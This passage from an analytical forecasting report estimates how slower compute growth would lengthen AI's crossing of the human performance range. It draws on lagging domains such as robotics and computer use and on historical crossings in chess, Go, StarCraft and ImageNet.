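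Gan's scenario applies strong automation to a whole crossing, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI makes research ten times as productive along the way. The crossing takes 18 months if compute grows four-fold a year, 22.5 months if it grows two-fold (a stretch factor of only 1.25), and about 32 months if it doesn't grow. The stretch is small because the crossing is so short that compute has little time to fall behind. In Gan's slower version, which takes 36 months, the stretch factor is about 1.45. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates, and the small stretch factors come mostly from the tenfold gain in productivity.

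### Stretch factors for effective compute

The table assumes that compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year and that algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year. On the old trend, the 2.5-OOM crossing takes 2.1 years. The budget evidence favors the cases in which algorithmic progress slows, but the lag and continued hiring make a stretch factor of 1.8 to 2.0 more likely than 2.2. A factor of 1.4 would require algorithms to improve as fast as before despite much slower growth in experiments, or AI to make up most of the difference. The 2026 evidence on automation makes it a serious possibility that AI will make up most of the difference, but nobody has yet measured gains large enough to bring the factor down to 1.

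| What happens to algorithms | Algorithmic gain a year after the slowdown | Stretch factor | 2.5-OOM crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They slow in proportion to compute, at once | 1.8× | 2.2 | 4.5 years |
| They slow with compute, but staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year | 1.9× | 2.0 | 4.2 years |
| They pay off only as training runs grow (extreme case) | 2× | 2.0 | 4.2 years |
| They slow in proportion to compute, after a lag | falls gradually toward 1.8× | 1.8–1.9 | 3.7–4.0 years |
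| They keep improving at the old rate | 3.5× | 1.4 | 3.0 years |
| AI makes progress 1.65 times as fast as before | 7.9× | 1.0 | 2.1 years |
| AI makes progress twice as fast as before | 12× | 0.9 | 1.8 years |

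## Domains AI reaches late, and past crossings under slow compute growth

A slowdown after 2030 can only lengthen crossings that are unfinished by then. AI already matches or beats the best people on many tests of mathematics, programming and contest problem-solving, so slower compute growth matters mainly for skills in which AI will still be below the average person in 2030. The crossing times calculated so far assume that compute in those domains grows no faster than frontier compute, which may be wrong because developers could move compute into a domain they had neglected. Several crossings took place decades ago, when compute grew slowly, so they provide a rough test of the formula.

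### Skills that lag behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes the broadest comparison of domains. It estimates time horizons from existing benchmark scores and from how long people take on the same tasks. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

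A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. If that lag held, computer use would reach the early-2025 level of software in early 2027, long before 2030. Part of the lag may be easy to fix. In one desktop benchmark, more than 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking explains the whole lag, since models also did badly on a web benchmark that gave them the page's underlying structure.

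If a domain trails software by a fixed number of doublings, the lag lasts longer when progress slows. If the compute slowdown lengthened the doubling time from four months to almost nine, a domain that trailed software by a factor of 40 to 100 would need four to five years, instead of two, to reach software's present level. Domains that depend on frontier models would therefore start crossing the human range later and take longer to cross it.

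METR estimates that self-driving has improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over one year for a domain that doubles every four months. The estimate comes from drivers' records of how far Tesla's driver-assistance software travels before a person has to take over. METR thinks Waymo's driverless taxis are probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish comparable data, so the slow trend may describe Tesla's software better than AI driving in general.

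METR's more recent work can't show whether these lags have changed. METR (2026) updated the software trend, and the tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Benchmarks also favor tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are the easiest for AI to improve at through reinforcement learning. METR points out that benchmarks barely cover the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Existing measurements may therefore miss the skills that AI reaches last.

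Robotic manipulation, from folding laundry to electrical work, is the clearest example of a skill in which AI is still well below the human average. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki argues that robots could handle general real-world tasks at human speed and with 90% reliability by the end of 2026. He calls this a "very provocative claim", concedes that robots don't yet meet either standard, and describes the available tests as primitive. Without good tests, it will be hard to tell when robots match the average person, which is when the crossing begins.

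### Moving compute into a neglected domain

Slower growth in frontier compute would not necessarily slow every domain. If a domain's largest training run uses 1% of frontier compute, its developers could increase that compute 100-fold even if frontier compute stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest robotic manipulation models typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other domains. The largest one it lists from 2025 used 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3% as much as Grok 4.

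Let *R* be the number of OOMs between the domain's largest run and the frontier's when the crossing begins. Suppose the domain's compute grows at the old rate $r_1$ until it reaches the frontier, and at the frontier's slower rate $r_2$ after that. Once it has caught up, its total growth equals *R* plus the frontier's own growth of $r_2T$. The crossing ends when this total equals the compute width *W*, so

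$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{r_1},\ \frac{W-R}{r_2}\right)$$

The table assumes that the domain's compute grows 4.5-fold a year until it catches up, while frontier compute grows two-fold.

| Domain's compute at the start, as a share of the frontier's | 1.5 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 years | 8.3 years | 14.0 years |
| 10% | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | 10.6 years |
| 1% | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |
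| 0.3% | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |
| Any share, if the frontier also keeps growing 4.5-fold | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |

A crossing avoids the slowdown entirely if the room for growth is at least 54% of the width. To meet that condition, a domain must start with less than about 16% of frontier compute for the narrowest range, 4.5% for the middle one and 0.5% for the widest. If robotics still used 0.3% of frontier compute in 2030, its developers could cross even the widest range at the old pace. They could cross it faster by raising compute more than 4.5-fold a year.

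The leading labs could afford this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final training runs took 12.3% and 22.6% of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with about a tenth at OpenAI. At OpenAI's ratio, a robot model trained with one-hundredth of the compute of all the final runs combined would use about a thousandth of the research budget, and one trained with as much compute as all of them would use about a tenth. These shares are of spending, and experiments probably use their chips less efficiently than final runs do. Companies outside the leading labs could also pay, since the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

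Each domain has less room to scale up if many need to do so at once. Nine extra programs, each as expensive as OpenAI's final runs, would use up the rest of its research budget and leave nothing for experiments. Suppose instead that ten domains each start at 1% of frontier compute and split one extra frontier-sized run. Each can then reach only 10% of the frontier, which gives it one order of magnitude of room instead of two. The middle crossing then takes 5.0 years instead of 3.8, and the widest takes 10.6 instead of 7.3.

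Many skills, such as law, accounting and computer use, already benefit from frontier compute because a general-purpose model learns them in the same training run. This leaves little room to increase their compute faster than frontier compute grows. A developer could still spend more on reinforcement learning for one of them, but only until that training took up a large part of the total budget. The objection is therefore strongest for domains with their own specialized models, such as robotics and parts of biology.

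Extra compute may also do little to speed up some late domains. Epoch AI does not think compute is holding robotics back. On the trend line it fits, training compute for the leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, as fast as frontier compute, yet robots still lack dexterity and generality. Part of that growth came from compute used to train a language model. The largest entries, from 2022, are robots that used Google's PaLM, and nearly all of their training compute went into PaLM. If robotics mainly lacks data, as some other fields do, its crossing will depend more on how quickly developers collect demonstrations and build simulations than on how quickly compute grows.

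Robotics could eventually borrow much more from frontier models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), robotics currently gains little from new frontier models because small vision-language models are good enough at understanding commands and recognizing objects. But above some threshold, a frontier model might control robots itself or greatly improve how developers train them. A compute slowdown would then delay the start of the crossing more than it would lengthen the crossing itself. If the threshold were one OOM beyond the 2030 frontier, developers would reach it in 3.3 years with two-fold annual compute growth, instead of 1.5 years with 4.5-fold growth, and robotic skill might then rise quickly.

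### Past crossings

AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for several games and two visual tasks. Most of those crossings happened before training compute began its rapid growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, or grew about 1.5-fold (0.17 OOMs) a year. This is close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. The 21-month estimate uses only 19 systems, and its interval runs from 17 to 29 months. After 2010, compute doubled about every six months.

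Two-fold growth would be slower than growth over the past decade but faster than growth before that. At the pre-2010 rate, a 2.5-OOM crossing would take 14.7 years.

Multiplying a past crossing time by the growth rate of compute gives the width the formula would need to match that time. The table's growth rates for chess and Go come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which tracked the computing power that programs used while playing. The other rows use Sevilla and colleagues' general trend, because nobody has good figures for those programs.

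| Domain | Range | Dates | Crossing time | Yearly growth of compute | Implied width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | 1957–2006 | 49 years | 1.4× | 6.9 OOMs |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner to about the world champion | 1956–61 to 1994 | 33–38 years | 1.5× | 5.6–6.4 OOMs |
| Go | Beginner to best human | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 years | 1.95× | over 8.7 OOMs |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | 1998–2018 | 20 years | 1.5×, then 4.3× from 2010 | 7.1 OOMs |
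| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 years | 4.3× | 1.9 OOMs |

ImageNet gives a width within the range of the modern estimates. The games give widths several OOMs larger.

Some of the dates for past crossings are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a chart that gives a 1957 program an Elo rating of 800 without a source. Its end point is firmer, a 2006 program rated 2902 when the highest human rating until then was 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the 1980s, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts from bot programmers' impression that a bot could beat a new player as soon as the game came out. It ends with AlphaStar's victory over one strong professional,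 which doesn't show that the program was better than every human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends with a match that the world champion abandoned because of illness after six draws.

AI crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly partly because the untrained and trained levels that define the range are close together. The untrained level is the median accuracy of five people, who scored between 74% and 89%, and the trained level is the better score of two people who had studied the categories. AI Impacts notes that nobody knows how well a highly talented and practiced person would do.

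Beginners are also a lower starting point than the average person in a profession, which this report uses. The average chess player has a rating of about 1500, which programs had passed by 1984 at the latest. Crossing the rest of the range took until 2006, at least 22 years. That is less than half the crossing time from beginner, and at 1.4-fold annual growth it implies a width of at least 3.1 OOMs. Much of the gap between chess and modern estimates may come from the choice of starting point.

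### Why the games took so long

The table's widths for chess and Go measure a different kind of compute from the one in the formula. Early chess programs had almost no training. Programmers wrote rules for judging a position, and the computer used its power during the game to look ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and each extra move multiplies the positions, and so the computing power needed, by ten.

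Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase (OOM) in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had independently expected about 200. At 242 points per OOM, going from a rating of 800 to today's best human rating of 2882 takes 8.6 OOMs. The programs' computing power grew by only about 6.9 OOMs during the crossing, which accounts for roughly 1,700 of the 2,100 points they gained. Better algorithms presumably supplied the rest. They probably contributed more than that, because hardware and algorithms improved together and the 242-point estimate therefore includes some of the gains from algorithms.

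Better algorithms can replace many years of hardware growth. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, was a supercomputer. With modern algorithms, AI could have finished crossing the human range in chess in 1994, 12 years before AI Impacts' date of 2006.

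Go programs changed even more than chess programs did. In 2006, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, and within a decade AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. Computing power explains 88% of the differences in strength between chess programs but only 49% between Go programs. With training methods like AlphaGo Zero's, the 1 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute that Davidson estimates for Go would take 3 to 10 years to add if compute doubled every year. That is far less than the three decades the crossing took historically, though that crossing began from a lower level.

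Small budgets also delayed these crossings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) traces the leading chess programs on the ordinary hardware of their day, from a 1984 machine with a 4 MHz processor to Shredder 9, which surpassed human players in 2005 on a 1,200 MHz processor. IBM's Deep Blue, which had a much larger budget, beat Kasparov eight years earlier, though one match doesn't prove that it had a higher rating. After that match, leading chess programs ran on cheaper hardware.

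StarCraft shows the same effect more clearly. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016. DeepMind beat a professional about two years later. The other 18 years of the crossing passed before a leading lab took up the problem. AlphaStar's 2019 version used more training compute than any other 2018 or 2019 model in Epoch AI's list of frontier models. The table's width of 7.1 OOMs for StarCraft assumes that compute grew steadily with the general trend, but most of the increase probably came all at once.

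### Evidence about two-fold growth

Go is the closest historical example of two-fold growth, since its programs' computing power nearly doubled every year from 1990. The crossing still took more than twice the 14 years that the formula gives for the widest modern range. This doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates for the 2030s are much too short, because Go's progress was held back in three ways. Most of the computing power went into search during play, the methods that finished the crossing arrived in its last decade, and until then no company had spent heavily on the problem. A skill that leading labs already train their models on would start the 2030s without those handicaps.

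These cases also can't test the stretch factor. The chess crossing took 16 times as long as the ImageNet crossing, but compute grew only 4.5 times as fast, in orders of magnitude per year, during the ImageNet crossing. Even if this difference in compute growth had its full effect on crossing time, it would explain less than a third of the ratio. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from differences in the tasks, the methods and the ranges of people compared. A proper test would need the same skill and methods at two different rates of compute growth, and no such pair exists.

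The available cases may not be typical either. Most are games, which have ratings, clear winners and many human players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to find how long machines took to go from average to superhuman in a range of skills, but researchers had often compared programs only with experts, so nobody knows when the crossing began for those tasks.

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, shows how slow the last part of a crossing can be. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that the first automated system, in 1996, was already just below expert level. It caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Google matched the specialists on both measures only in 2016. Johnson puts the delay at about ten years, but the dates are 20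 years apart. Even ten years is a long time to close such a small gap, which fits Redwood Research's view that the last steps toward the best humans take the most compute. A simpler explanation is that few people worked on the problem until deep learning made it attractive, and the record isn't enough to tell which is right.
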